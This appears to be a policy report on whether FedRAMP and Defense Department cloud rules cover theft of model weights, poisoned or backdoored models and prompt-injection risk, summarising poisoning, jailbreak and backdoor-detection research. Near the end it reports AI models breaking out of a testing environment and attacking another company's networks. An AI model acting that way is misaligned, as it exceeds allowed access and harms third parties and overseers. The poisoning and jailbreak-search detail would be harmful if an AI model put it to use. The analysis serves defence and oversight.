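An intruder obtains a researcher's password and copies a model's weights from the developer's training cluster. The intruder alters nothing and never enters the cloud that serves agencies. That cloud holds a Class C certification, runs the same version of the model, and keeps working normally. The developer finds the copying in its logs three weeks later.

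Under FedRAMP's rules, the outcome of a theft of weights at the developer depends on whether the assessment covered the training cluster and whether anyone must tell the agencies about the theft. Model weights do not appear in the rules on scope and incidents, so any answer is an interpretation of general wording, and FedRAMP could overrule it.

### The training cluster and the Minimum Assessment Scope

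FedRAMP's *Minimum Assessment Scope* (2026) requires a provider in Class B, C or D to identify the information resources that an assessment will cover. These include everything "likely to handle federal customer data" and everything likely to affect the data's confidentiality, integrity or availability (roughly, that the wrong people can't read it, nobody improperly changes it, and users can get it when they need it). The provider decides which resources meet these tests and records the result in its certification package.

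FedRAMP (2026) defines its key terms broadly. Handling information means taking any possible action with it, and information resources include a company's staff and policies as well as its machines and code. "Likely" means only "a reasonable degree of probability based on context". A training cluster is certainly an information resource, so whether the assessment must cover it depends on its connection to federal customer data.

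If the developer hosts the service itself, its training cluster probably doesn't handle agencies' data. According to *ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform for FedRAMP*, for example, OpenAI gives government customers a separate address for their requests and promises not to train models on customer data. If a developer keeps that promise, nothing an agency uploads should reach the training cluster. A developer that did train on an agency's records would have to include the cluster in the scope of its approval.

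The cluster could still be in scope because of its likely effect on the data. Copying the weights doesn't affect the data, but FedRAMP defines scope by resource and not by type of attack, so the provider also has to consider what else could go wrong there. An intruder who can copy the weights may be able to alter them. If the altered model reached the government cloud, it would process every document that agency staff upload, and an assistant with access to mailboxes could leak their contents. If the cluster is in scope for that reason, the assessor has to look at who can log in to it and what it records, which would also help against theft.

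The developer could reply that this chain of events is possible but unlikely. A new model normally goes through testing and approval before it reaches customers, and the cluster may have no connection to the government servers. FedRAMP also wants providers to draw boundaries "narrowly enough to avoid unnecessary review". Its January 2025 draft *RFC-0004 Boundary Policy* listed development environments among the services that could stay outside the assessment, as long as a compromise was unlikely to affect federal information directly.

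That draft helps the developer less than it seems to, because FedRAMP has since replaced it and the current rule does not require the effect on the data to be direct. A reviewer cannot find a backdoor by reading weights, so the approval step offers much less protection against a compromised cluster than it would for ordinary software.

The machines that can write the final weights probably belong in the assessment, and those that only hold copies for experiments probably do not, though the intruder could have stolen the weights from either. The provider makes the first judgment about scope and has a good reason to keep it small, since each additional item takes time and money to assess.

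Agencies can at least check what the provider decided. OpenAI, for example, lets them review its Minimum Assessment Scope in an online portal. A provider may also add a supplement about matters outside the scope, such as how it protects its weights, but FedRAMP does not certify anything in the supplement.

### When another company hosts the model

Suppose a cloud company serves the model from its own government data centers, and the weights are stolen from the developer that supplied them. In its second draft of the scope rule, *RFC-0005 Minimum Assessment Scope Standard* (2025), FedRAMP proposed to include every part of an uncertified outside service that met the scope test, but only the configuration and use of a certified one. The final rule covers all information resources that meet the test, with no exception for those of other companies, so the developer's cluster could in principle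 qualify just as the cloud company's own could.

But a cloud company can't send an assessor into another company's cluster without permission. FedRAMP has a lighter duty for resources that an assessment does not entirely cover, which it calls third-party information resources. When one of them meets the scope test, the provider must document four things:

- how the service generally uses and configures it
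- why the service uses it
- measures that reduce its potential impact on federal customer data
- compensating controls, which make up for a missing safeguard, that reduce the same impact

A cloud company could do this for a language model in a few sentences. It might write that it runs a certain version of the model on its own servers because customers asked for it, that it verifies a signature before loading the weights, and that it stops the model from opening web links. An agency worried about tampering would find this useful, but the entry would cover all four items without mentioning who can copy the weights at the developer, or whether anyone has.

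On a stricter reading, the cloud company would not have to document anything about the developer's security under the third-party rule. Once the company has copied the weight file to its own servers, the assessment covers the file entirely, so the file is arguably no longer a third-party resource. The cluster that produced the file remains outside the assessment, but the service does not use the cluster.

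The company would still have to deal with supply chain risk. Under FedRAMP's *Supply Chain Risk* (2026), it can monitor outside software partly through contracts that require suppliers to notify it of problems. A sensible contract with a developer would require notice if the weights were stolen. FedRAMP does not require that term, because the indicator concerns "upstream vulnerabilities" and a theft creates no new flaw in the file.

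The third-party rule works better when a company sends its customers' prompts to a model that someone else runs. For example, a document-search service might forward an agency's questions, along with passages from the agency's files, to a developer's API. The API then handles federal customer data, so the search company must document the API.

Since November 2, 2026, agencies have been able to find some of this information without requesting a certification package. FedRAMP (2026) added a tab to its public Marketplace pages that lists a product's third-party resources, shows how the product uses each one, and separates certified resources from uncertified ones. The "certified" label describes the supplier's cloud service, but the supplier may also have left its training cluster out of that assessment.

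FedRAMP does not assess a model that an agency installs and runs itself in rented cloud space. It covers the rented cloud but not independent software that a customer installs there. A developer could therefore sell an agency a copy of its weights without anyone assessing the model or the developer's cluster for FedRAMP.

### Whether a wrong answer damages federal customer data

The theft in this case does not change the model's answers. But the thief could use the weights to design inputs that make the model give false answers, and an intruder who altered the weights could change the answers directly. Whether FedRAMP's rules cover such harm depends on whether a false answer damages the integrity of federal customer data.

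FedRAMP defines federal customer data as everything that an agency or its users "upload, store, or otherwise supply" to a cloud service for processing or storage. The definition does not mention the service's output. Suppose an analyst uploads an inspection report and asks for a summary, and the model leaves out a failed safety test. The summary is dangerously wrong, but on a narrow reading no federal customer data has been compromised, because the report is intact and nobody unauthorized has read it.

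FedRAMP's change of wording supports the narrow reading. Its April 2025 draft referred to "federal information", which includes information created for the government as well as information the government supplies. A summary that a service writes for an agency would fit that description fairly well. FedRAMP chose a narrower term for the final rules.

Supporters of a broader reading can argue that answers rarely stay separate from the data. If the analyst saves the summary in the service, an authorized user has stored it there. If the conversation continues, the service normally sends the earlier answer back to the model as part of the next input. An assistant with permission to edit files can also overwrite an agency's figures with wrong ones, which damages the integrity of data that, on any reading, the agency supplied. They can add that FedRAMP expressly excludes account information, metadata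 and telemetry but not answers.

The narrow reading therefore fits an output that someone reads and discards, and the broad reading fits one that the service stores or acts on. An agency that wants more certainty can use its contract to require the provider to protect outputs. FedRAMP acknowledges that contracts may cover additional data, but such a contract would not change the definition FedRAMP uses for certification.

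### Whether the developer must report the theft

FedRAMP uses federal law's definition of an incident, which covers any event that unlawfully jeopardizes information or an information system, as well as violations of law or security policy. A theft of weights at the developer plainly qualifies. FedRAMP's *Incident Evaluation and Communication* (2026) requires a provider to evaluate each incident promptly, but it requires a report only if the incident affects, or is likely to affect, the confidentiality or integrity of federal customer data.

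When the developer hosts the service, it would have to evaluate the theft but would most likely conclude that it has nothing to report. Weights that it made before any agency became a customer are not federal customer data, and the intruder accessed nothing that agencies had supplied. FedRAMP's workflow ends if the developer decides that the theft is not reportable.

The developer would probably have to report the theft, however, if the same password also opened the government environment and the developer could not confirm from the environment's logs that the intruder had stayed out. It would also have a strong reason to report if it had fine-tuned the stolen weights on an agency's records, because those records can be recovered from the model. FedRAMP recognized this link in its January 2025 draft, which applied its limits on reusing federal information to "machine learning models trained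 on federal information".

It is harder to say whether the risk of a later attack makes the theft reportable. Stolen weights help an attacker prepare inputs that defeat the deployed model and might expose an agency's data. Such an attack would have a reasonable degree of probability if the thief were a foreign intelligence service known to target that agency, but probably not if the thief were a criminal who wanted to run the model without paying.

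The 2026 rules made this argument harder. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that providers used to report incidents involving even a "potential" loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability, but now report them only if an effect on the data is at least "likely". It is much clearer that a theft of weights creates a potential loss than a likely one.

A Class C provider has an hour to send its first report of a reportable incident if it rates the incident at one of the three highest levels of severity, and a Class D provider has 15 minutes. A provider that doesn't rate the incident must treat it as the most severe kind.

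But the time limit for reporting starts only when the provider has decided that it must report. FedRAMP explained in its June 3, 2026 notice, *Initial Outcome of RFC-0031 Updated Incident Communications Procedures*, that a provider which regularly waits days before evaluating incidents does not violate the procedures, though agencies may reconsider using that provider. This is hard to reconcile with the duty to evaluate incidents promptly. Providers with pilot certifications, such as the one for ChatGPT Enterprise, also don't have to follow the new incident rules until January 1, 2027, and have a grace period until their first independent assessment after that date.

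Agencies would probably not learn of the theft from their regular reports either. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, a provider must list in its quarterly report the incidents it has reported, or attest that there were none. A developer that had rightly judged the theft unreportable could make that attestation for the quarter in which its weights were stolen.

If another company hosts the model, that company has the duty to report, but it may never learn of the theft. Even a developer with its own FedRAMP certification has to consider only its own service's federal customers, and FedRAMP doesn't require it to warn agencies that use the same model through another company's cloud.

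### FedRAMP's explanation of what reporting is for

The June notice also comes closest to an official answer. Some commenters on the draft had confused FedRAMP's reporting with the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), a law about incidents in certain companies' own operations, whether or not they have federal customers. FedRAMP replied that its own rules are meant to alert an affected agency so that it can respond, not to provide "overall intelligence or insight into incidents related to potential national security ...".

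This strongly supports the view that FedRAMP does not require a developer to report a theft that does not affect agencies' data. A stolen model matters mainly because of what a rival state or criminal could do with it, and FedRAMP was distinguishing that kind of national security concern from its own. However, the notice doesn't mention model weights or settle whether an assessment should cover a training cluster. A developer may also have to report the theft under CIRCIA or another law, which FedRAMP regards as a separate matter.

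FedRAMP also no longer expects providers to report incidents directly to CISA when they involve agency customers. Affected agencies must now report these incidents themselves, because a cloud provider cannot know how much the exposed data matters. That makes sense for leaked files, some of which may already be public, but it works badly for stolen weights, because agencies cannot report the theft to CISA if they never hear of it.

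### What IL4, IL5 and IL6 add

DISA's *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025) contains the Defense Department's extra requirements for cloud companies. At IL2, DISA accepts the risk that remains after a FedRAMP Moderate assessment and does no further assessment, so IL2 covers a theft of weights at the developer to the same extent as FedRAMP. For IL4, a provider can start from Moderate and add defense controls, or start from FedRAMP High and pass some further checks, according to the assessment firm Schellman. IL5 and IL6 both start from High.

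DISA's main additions concern location, staff, network connections and separation from other customers. Defense users normally connect through one of two department networks, NIPRNet for unclassified work and SIPRNet for Secret work.

| Requirement | IL4 | IL5 | IL6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separation | Strong virtual separation from other customers on the same hardware | Physical separation from customers outside the federal government | A dedicated, self-contained Secret environment |
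| Location of data | Under US legal jurisdiction | Under US legal jurisdiction | Under US legal jurisdiction, in facilities approved for classified work |
| Staff with access | US citizens, nationals or "U.S. Persons", after a background investigation | As at IL4, with a deeper investigation for staff who can reach customer data | US citizens with at least a Secret clearance |
| Connection | Approved gateways for users on NIPRNet; some other customers may use the internet | As at IL4 | Private links to SIPRNet, or other approved circuits |

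Physical separation at IL5 is less settled than it looks in the table. Another passage in the guide allows logical separation for unclassified services, including those at IL5, and DISA says it is reviewing the IL5 section.

DISA wrote these requirements to protect the department's data, but they also help protect the deployed weights, which are on the same machines. At IL4, an attacker might rent space on shared hardware and try to get past the virtual separation to the memory that holds the model. Physical separation at IL5 prevents members of the public from renting space on that hardware. The staff requirements reduce the chance that a malicious administrator will copy the weights. The location requirement does less against hackers, but makes it harder for a foreign government to seize the servers.

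Encryption is a partial exception. DISA wants defense customers to be able to control the keys to their own stored data, so that even the provider's staff cannot easily read it. But the weights belong to the provider, which needs to read them to run the model, so a customer's keys do not protect the weights.

The connection requirements limit what a thief can do to the deployed model after stealing the developer's copy of the weights. A thief who uses the stolen weights to design a harmful input still has to get that input to the deployed model. A service on SIPRNet does not accept requests from the internet, so the thief cannot simply send the input that way. The thief could still plant it in a document that an analyst later brings onto the network.

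None of these four requirements protects the original weights in the training cluster. For example, a foreign researcher whom DISA would bar from administering an IL5 service's servers could lawfully train the model that runs on them and keep a copy for experiments. At IL6, DISA expects the infrastructure to be "an exact or close copy" of the provider's commercial offering. If that includes the model, one copy of the weights could sit in a Secret enclave while others remain on commercial machines. In the earlier example with nine copies outside the government cloud, this protection would affect only the government copy's 0.1% chance of theft.

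DISA's limits on nationality depend on access to systems that process or store defense data, and a training cluster normally does neither. A supporter of a broader reading could still point to DISA's concern about staff who "have responsibilities that can affect the security" of technology that processes defense information. Engineers who train a model fit that description, since they could plant a backdoor in it.

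When a service runs on another company's cloud, the provider must disclose that cloud, and DISA assesses it as part of the main service if it has no provisional authorization of its own. This would cover a developer that answers prompts through an API, but probably not one that only supplies a weight file, because a file is not a cloud service. Section 1513 could cover that second developer once the department turns it into contract terms.

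The department defines its data more broadly than FedRAMP does. It owns everything "placed or created by DOD users" in a cloud service unless the contract provides otherwise. A summary that an officer asks a model to write is arguably created by the officer, so the department has a stronger argument than a civilian agency that a corrupted answer harms its data. But a theft of the model's weights that doesn't change its answers would not affect that data.

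### Theft and tampering compared

Both regimes deal better with a theft from the approved cloud. The servers that run the model handle agencies' data, so they fall within FedRAMP's scope. An intruder there is also much more likely to affect that data, which would make the incident reportable. But the theft might still go unreported if the provider's logs showed that the intruder had reached only the storage for the weights.

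Tampering fits FedRAMP's definitions more easily than theft does, because an altered model can change or expose the information agencies supply. If a developer discovered a backdoor that copied users' emails into web links, the hosting provider would have to report the backdoor once it learned of it. A backdoor that made the model write insecure code would be a harder case, because it is unclear whether the model's answers count as federal customer data. At IL6, the closed environment would make it difficult for a tampered model to send anything to an outsider, wherever the tampering took place.

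The table is based on the more likely reading of each rule. The last column covers only what DISA's requirements on separation, location, staff and connections add to FedRAMP.

| Danger | FedRAMP | Added at IL4 to IL6 |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of the hosted copy | In scope; reportable if the intrusion is likely to affect agencies' data | Substantial protection, strongest at IL6 |
| Theft at the developer | In scope only if the stolen copy was on machines that can write the final weights; probably not reportable | Nothing for the original; restricted connections make the deployed copy harder to attack |
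| Tampering before delivery | A stronger case for including the developer's cluster; reportable if the altered model is likely to leak or change agencies' data | Little to prevent it; isolation at IL6 limits where a tampered model can send data |
| Tampering after delivery | In scope; integrity checks can detect a changed file if the provider applies them to the weights | Fewer people and networks can reach the file |

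## Whether an assessment would detect a tampered or easily manipulated model

An assessor could pass a model with a backdoor even if FedRAMP read its scope rules as broadly as possible and had the assessor examine the developer's training cluster as well as the servers that run the model. Assessors mostly collect evidence about the computers and people around a model, which reveals little about how the model will respond to a hidden trigger or a letter worded to manipulate it.

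### What assessors collect

FedRAMP's *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026) uses a firewall to illustrate the two parts of an assessment. In verification, the provider shows that it has set up the firewall rules it described. In validation, it shows that the firewall actually blocks traffic, for example with figures on the traffic it has blocked. Assessors must examine the security measures, including the underlying code where appropriate, and not just documents and screenshots. FedRAMP also expects them to question the provider's engineers and check the explanations independently.

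These methods are good for finding out whether a former employee can still copy the weights or whether anyone reads the logs, but they are less useful for examining the weights themselves.

| Evidence | What it could reveal | What it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration data | Who can change the weights, and which tools the model may use | A backdoor from training |
| Event logs | Someone copying the weight file, or the model opening a strange link | Poisoned documents that arrived through normal data collection |
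| Vulnerability and malware scans | Known flaws in the software around the model, or harmful code hidden in the model file | Harmful behavior stored in the weights |
| Penetration tests | A way into the machines that hold the weights | Obedience to hidden instructions, unless the testers try some |
| File hashes | Any change after someone calculated the hash | Any change before then |

A provider also cannot submit a chatbot's output about its own condition as factual evidence. FedRAMP defines "deterministic telemetry" as verifiable, reproducible data about a system and excludes anything generative AI produces. This is sensible, since whoever planted a backdoor could also have trained the model to deny it.

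Penetration tests come closest to testing a model's behavior, but they have traditionally had other targets. Guidance that FedRAMP (2022) published five months before the release of ChatGPT made six lines of attack mandatory:

- phishing the provider's staff
- attacking the service from outside
- getting from a customer's account into the provider's management systems
- getting from one customer's account into another's
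- attacking through a mobile app
- attacking through software on the customer's own device

Each of these lines of attack leads to an account, a machine or a customer's data, and none involves manipulating a model into misbehaving. Assessors could add others that suited the service, so the guidance allowed a test of hidden instructions but did not require one.

The phishing exercise would be a good pattern for such a test. FedRAMP wanted the fake emails to bypass the provider's spam filters because the exercise measured how people behave when a bad email gets through. The tester then counted how many people opened the link and entered a password. A tester could similarly count how often the model followed hidden instructions, first with the filters around it off and then with them on, to see how much the filters help.

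A newer FedRAMP rule, *Vulnerability Detection and Response* (2026), may make this kind of testing more common. It requires providers in Classes B, C and D to keep searching for vulnerabilities with "appropriate techniques", and gives penetration testing and bug bounties as examples. The rule becomes mandatory on December 7, 2026, with a grace period until March 7, 2027. It applies to both 20x and Rev5, so it partly makes up for the lack of any Key Security Indicator on attack testing.

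FedRAMP defines a vulnerability as any attribute of hardware, software or procedure that could help someone defeat the protections on a system or its information. A model's tendency to follow hidden instructions arguably qualifies. FedRAMP also treats a vulnerability as reachable from the internet even if the affected machine has no internet connection, as long as the machine receives harmful input that came from the internet. A letter sent over the internet with instructions hidden in white text on a white background would be such an input.

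If a provider accepted this reading but could not fully fix the problem, it would probably have to record an "accepted vulnerability". Providers must list these in their quarterly reports, according to Davis Wright Tremaine, so agencies would have a written record of the weakness. But the definition does not mention language models, and a provider could reply that its product is meant to follow instructions in text.

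### How hashing and signing work

A signed hash is the best evidence about tampering that an assessor can easily collect. For a model with three weights, 12, 7 and 30, a toy hash could multiply each weight by its position, add the results to get 12 + 14 + 90 = 116, and keep the last two digits, 16. If someone changes the second weight from 7 to 8, the hash becomes 18, which exposes the change. This toy function has only 100 possible results, so a forger could quickly find another file that also produces 16. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, has about 10^77 possible results, and there is no publicly known practical way to make two files share one.

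A hash is not enough by itself, because an intruder who can replace the weights on a server may also be able to replace the list of approved hashes. A digital signature deals with this problem. When one company trains a model and another hosts it, the process works as follows:

1. The developer finishes training and calculates the hash of the weight file.
2. It uses a private key, a secret number that only the developer holds, to produce a signature for that hash.
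3. It sends the file and the signature to the cloud company.
4. The cloud company calculates the hash of the file it received.
5. It uses the developer's public key, which anyone may know, to check that the signature belongs to that hash.
6. Its servers load the weights only if the check succeeds.

A signature check can detect changes made to a model file after the developer signs it. If an intruder at the cloud company changes a weight, the check will fail, because the intruder cannot sign the altered file without the developer's private key. But the check cannot detect a backdoor that was in the model before it was signed. Suppose an outsider gets poisoned documents into the training data, and the developer unknowingly trains a backdoor into the model and then signs it. The file will pass the cloud company's check because it is exactly the file the developer signed.

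Signing also has two practical complications. First, cloud companies sometimes store weights less precisely to make a model cheaper to run. This changes most of the values in the file, so the company has to hash and sign the converted version, and the assessor should find out who can run the conversion. Second, a service depends on things outside the weight file, such as standing instructions to the model and filters that screen its inputs. An intruder could switch off a filter without changing the hash of the weights.

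### How few documents can plant a backdoor

A signature would matter less if poisoning a model before signing were very difficult. In October 2025, a team from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities found that 250 documents were enough to poison every size of model they tested (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would be impractical for large models because they train on so much text.

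They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, using about 20 tokens (words or fragments of words) of training text for each weight. They also trained versions of the two smaller models on half or double that amount of text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the text and ran each combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase but behave normally otherwise. Souly and colleagues measured success by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, as gibberish is. They considered an increase of 50 a sign of noticeable damage. With 250 documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 in models of all four sizes, but the attack failed with 100 documents.

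For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. If the same number worked on a model with a trillion weights, trained on 20 tokens per weight, the poisoned share would be about one token in 48 million. That extrapolation is unreliable because such a model would be about 77 times larger than any in the experiment, but the results give no sign that size protects a model.

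The study is limited by its use of gibberish, which is easy to teach and measure but would be more a nuisance to an agency than a disaster. Teaching a model to write insecure code only in certain files would be subtler and might take more documents. The attacker also has to get the documents past the developer's filters. Later training on clean text can also weaken a backdoor, as Souly and colleagues found with one that made a model switch from English to German.

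They also tested a more worrying attack on the later training that teaches a model to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests. Poisoned examples taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present, but it still refused them otherwise. The number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the data. An assessor who tested the model's refusals without the trigger would have seen it pass.

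### Methods for detecting a backdoor

The second backdoor, which changed the language, also shows why triggers are so hard to guess. Souly and colleagues tried phrases that looked similar to the real trigger, and these rarely set off the change. A tester who gets almost every word of a trigger right may therefore see nothing unusual and have no sign that the guess was close.

Researchers have had more success when they can look inside the model. In *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft describe a scanner that needs the weights but no knowledge of the trigger. It detected 36 of 41 models (about 88%) with a backdoor that produced one fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models.

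Those results are encouraging, but 13 models is a small sample. A scanner that wrongly flagged a fifth of all clean models would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13. A fixed output is also easier to look for than insecure code that differs each time. A capable attacker would also test a backdoor against published scanners before using it.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and challenged four teams to identify it. Three teams had the weights and the training data, and all three succeeded. The fourth could only query the model, and it failed. The hidden goal did not depend on a trigger, so a backdoor that did would probably have been even harder to find through queries.

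An agency that tests a commercial chatbot is in the same position as the fourth team. A FedRAMP assessor could in principle do better, since FedRAMP wants technical review of the measures that providers rely on. But the assessor reviews whatever measures the provider has documented. If the provider lists a hash check as its protection against tampering, the assessor will examine the hash check and has no reason to ask for a backdoor scan.

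### Why robustness needs a rate instead of a pass

Manipulation is easier to test for than tampering because the tester doesn't have to find a secret phrase. Any input that manipulates the model is a finding, and large public contests have produced many. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, July 2025) describes a competition in which participants attacked 22 AI agents across 44 realistic scenarios. They made 1.8 million attempts to get the agents to break their rules, and more than 60,000 succeeded.

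That is a success rate of roughly 3%, but attackers can try again. Nearly all the agents broke their rules on most of the tested behaviors within 10 to 100 attempts.

An attack with a low success rate can be nearly certain to work if the attacker can repeat it many times. If an attacker emails an agency 500 letters, each with an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.99^500, or about 99%.

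A pass or fail result hides this. If an assessor makes 100 attempts on the same model, the chance that none succeeds is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so more than a third of such tests would give the model a perfect score. The table shows the chance of at least one success for different success rates per attempt.

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 500 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
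| 3% | 26% | 95% | Nearly 100% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 39% |

Real attempts are not independent. A model that resists an attack once will usually resist it again, so sending 500 copies of a failed letter may achieve nothing. But an attacker who learns from each failure can do much better than a calculation that assumes independence would predict. A useful test report would therefore give the number of attempts, the number of successes, and how much time and skill the attackers had.

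Defenses often look effective until someone adapts attacks to them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) re-examined 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and hidden instructions. Most of the original papers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but attacks adapted to each defense succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses. An assessor who ran a fixed list of known attacks would have gotten results closer to those in the original papers.

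Newer models may well be harder to manipulate than the ones in these 2025 studies. But an agency cannot tell how much harder from a FedRAMP certificate, which does not include how often attempts to manipulate the model succeed.

Ordinary configuration checks help limit the damage when manipulation succeeds. For example, OpenAI gives government users of ChatGPT on the web an offline search tool, which reads stored copies of web pages instead of live ones. A stored page can still contain a hidden instruction, but the model can't use that tool to send an agency's data to an attacker's live website. Restrictions like this work however persuasive the instruction is, and an assessor can verify them with confidence.

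### What a thief gains from holding the weights

When someone attacks a model through its public service, the provider can log each attempt, limit how many the attacker makes, and close the account. A thief who has the weights can make millions of attempts on private machines, and the provider sees nothing until the thief uses an input that already works on the public service.

The thief can also search more efficiently for inputs that get past the model's refusals. An ordinary user sees only the model's answer, which might be a refusal every time. Someone with the weights can calculate how each small change to an input affects the probability of the answer they want, even while the model is still refusing, and keep the changes that help.

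The usefulness of such inputs depends on whether they also work on the deployed model. In the best-known study, *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Zou, Wang and colleagues used open models to develop inputs and then tried them on commercial models whose weights they did not have. The success rate ranged from about 2% on Anthropic's Claude 2 to over 80% on OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Developers have since trained newer models to resist such attacks, so the exact figures don't apply to current services. In the later contest, attacks also often carried over from one model to another.

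These experiments probably understate the advantage of a thief who has the deployed model's weights. The researchers relied on two different models sharing a weakness, whereas the thief's copy would be identical to the deployed model. An input that worked on the copy could still fail on the deployed system because of differences outside the model, such as filters, standing instructions or an agency's settings. The thief could copy some of these and would have to guess the rest.

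The provider can make the stolen copy less useful by replacing the deployed model. An input that works on one set of weights may fail on the next, although inputs that work on different companies' models will probably often work on two versions from the same company. Frequent updates therefore offer some protection against a thief, but they also make any test of the model go out of date.

### When a new model enters a certified service

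OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on July 9, 2026, and, according to Kelley, added it to the certified ChatGPT Enterprise service for federal customers the next day.

That was possible under FedRAMP's change rules. FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026) sorts significant changes (those likely to substantively affect a system's security or privacy) into four types.

| Type of change | Typical example | Notice to agencies | Outside assessment |
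|---|---|---|---|
| Routine recurring | Normal fixes and patches | None | None required |
| Adaptive | A larger update that brings no serious new risk | Within 10 business days after the change | None required |
| Transformative | Moving to a different cloud infrastructure | At least 30 and again at least 10 business days before, then further notices afterwards | Recommended where a person's judgment is necessary |
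| Certification class change | Moving the whole service from Class B to Class C | Outside the notification rules | A new assessment |

FedRAMP gives "adding models to existing approved AI services" as an example of an adaptive change, as long as it does not expose federal customer data to new services. GPT-5.6 seems to fit this description almost exactly. Kelley's report does not mention how OpenAI classified the change, but if OpenAI treated it as adaptive, it did not need permission or a new assessment.

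The new rules were still optional for existing certifications in July and become mandatory on January 1, 2027, again with a grace period. The delay makes little difference because FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notifications*, the version for the pilot under which OpenAI gained its authorization, contains the same example and deadline.

If OpenAI finished the change on July 10, it had until July 24 to tell agencies, so staff could have used the new models for two weeks before their agency received a formal notice. If the change had counted as transformative, OpenAI would have had to send a first notice in late May, about a month before it showed GPT-5.6 even to selected partners.

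An adaptive notice must include a security or business impact analysis, a plan for checking the affected safeguards, and a summary of any new risks. FedRAMP also lets providers include anything else they think relevant. A careful provider could add the hash of the new weights and its latest test results on hidden instructions, but FedRAMP does not ask for either.

The government did test GPT-5.6 through a separate channel. *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department cleared the model for wide release after weeks of testing, during which only about 20 vetted partners could use it. The change rules did not require OpenAI to share any of those results with the agencies that used its service.

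FedRAMP's *Delivering Significant Change* (2026) defends the notification system as a way to reduce the burden on agencies and give the government new capabilities without undue delay. The system can also improve security, because if GPT-5.6 resists hidden instructions better than GPT-5.5, every week spent on approval keeps agencies on GPT-5.5. The White House budget office also told FedRAMP in 2024 to develop processes that don't require advance government approval.

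But a new model probably does not always belong in the adaptive category. FedRAMP reserves that category for changes without substantive potential risks requiring in-depth assessment, and it tells providers to follow its definitions precisely. New weights could contain a backdoor that the old ones lacked, and they may also give the model more dangerous abilities. Kelley reports that a combination of OpenAI models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, broke out of a testing environment and attacked the networks of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. An agency could reasonably call such abilities a substantive potential risk.

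The example makes sense only if one judges a change by where federal data goes. A new model on the same servers doesn't send the data anywhere new. FedRAMP counts a new AI capability as transformative if it affects that data in a different way, for instance by training on it. When OpenAI announced its authorization in April, it said that agencies would soon be able to use Codex Cloud, a coding tool. Adding Codex Cloud might have required at least six weeks' notice if it handled their data differently, but a model that writes much of the code could change with no advance notice.

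A service with a new model will eventually undergo a regular assessment. Under 20x, FedRAMP requires an independent assessment of every Key Security Indicator at least once a year. If the strongest model changes about every four months, some models could become the strongest and be overtaken between two assessments. The wait can be longer under Rev5. Assessors must check integrity protections every year for Classes C and D, but may leave change control and supplier reviews for up to three years. FedRAMP recommends checking everything each time. Even then, the assessor would check how the provider manages changes, and would not have to compare the old and new models' behavior.

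An update that keeps the old name could be harder to notice. Suppose a provider retrains its model to fix a few errors and doesn't rename it. The provider might call this a normal improvement within its regular development cycle. FedRAMP lists such improvements among routine recurring changes, for which providers should not send formal notices. An agency that had spent a month testing the model would then be using different weights without knowing it, unless the provider published a hash of each version.

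## Whether the certification system could carry out model checks

Some reformers would base model checks on FedRAMP. Researchers at RAND suggested an AI extension to it, and Michael Boyce wanted a similar process for generative AI. Both ideas would work only if a system designed for clouds could also handle AI models, which are harder to check. FedRAMP's handling of one Microsoft product gives some reason to doubt that it could.

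### The Microsoft GCC High case

GCC High is a version of Microsoft's Office 365, including email and Teams, for customers with sensitive government data. The Justice Department approved it in early 2020 and soon deployed it. It reached FedRAMP for final review that April. *Federal Cyber Experts Thought Microsoft’s Cloud Was “a Pile of Shit”* (Dudley and Burke, 2026), written for the news organization ProPublica, reconstructs the review from internal documents and interviews.

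FedRAMP's reviewers asked for diagrams of how data travels between servers and how Microsoft encrypts it in transit. Without them, a reviewer can't tell whether someone who intercepts an email would get readable text. Team members said Amazon and Google routinely supplied this kind of detail. Microsoft called the request too challenging, so the reviewers suggested starting with one service, the email platform Exchange Online. Months later the company sent a paper on its encryption strategy that left out where along the way it encrypted and decrypted the data.

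In October 2023, after 480 hours of review and 18 technical sessions, FedRAMP's interim director ended the talks and told Microsoft it would have to start over. Two months later, the Justice Department's chief information officer took Microsoft's side at a meeting with FedRAMP.

Pete Waterman, who became FedRAMP's director in 2024, reopened the review with a new team, which set the diagrams aside and looked at other evidence. The team finished reviewing only Exchange Online and Teams, but it found fundamental problems, including with how Microsoft scanned for vulnerabilities and how quickly it fixed them. The team reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture".

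FedRAMP authorized GCC High anyway, on December 26, 2024. The team explained in its summary that refusing would affect the agencies already using the product. FedRAMP attached conditions for continued oversight and a cover report warning of unknown risks.

Microsoft maintains that GCC High meets federal requirements, that the company found other ways to share the information, and that FedRAMP never sent it the team's findings. John Bergin, who represented Microsoft in the talks, said that no standard existed for the diagrams. GSA says FedRAMP's role is to give agencies enough information, not to decide whether a service is secure enough, but that doesn't really answer the reviewers' complaint that the information was missing. Bergin's point is better, and it would apply to models too. If FedRAMP asked for proof that a model had no backdoor, a developer could fairly ask what would count as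 proof, and nobody has a settled answer.

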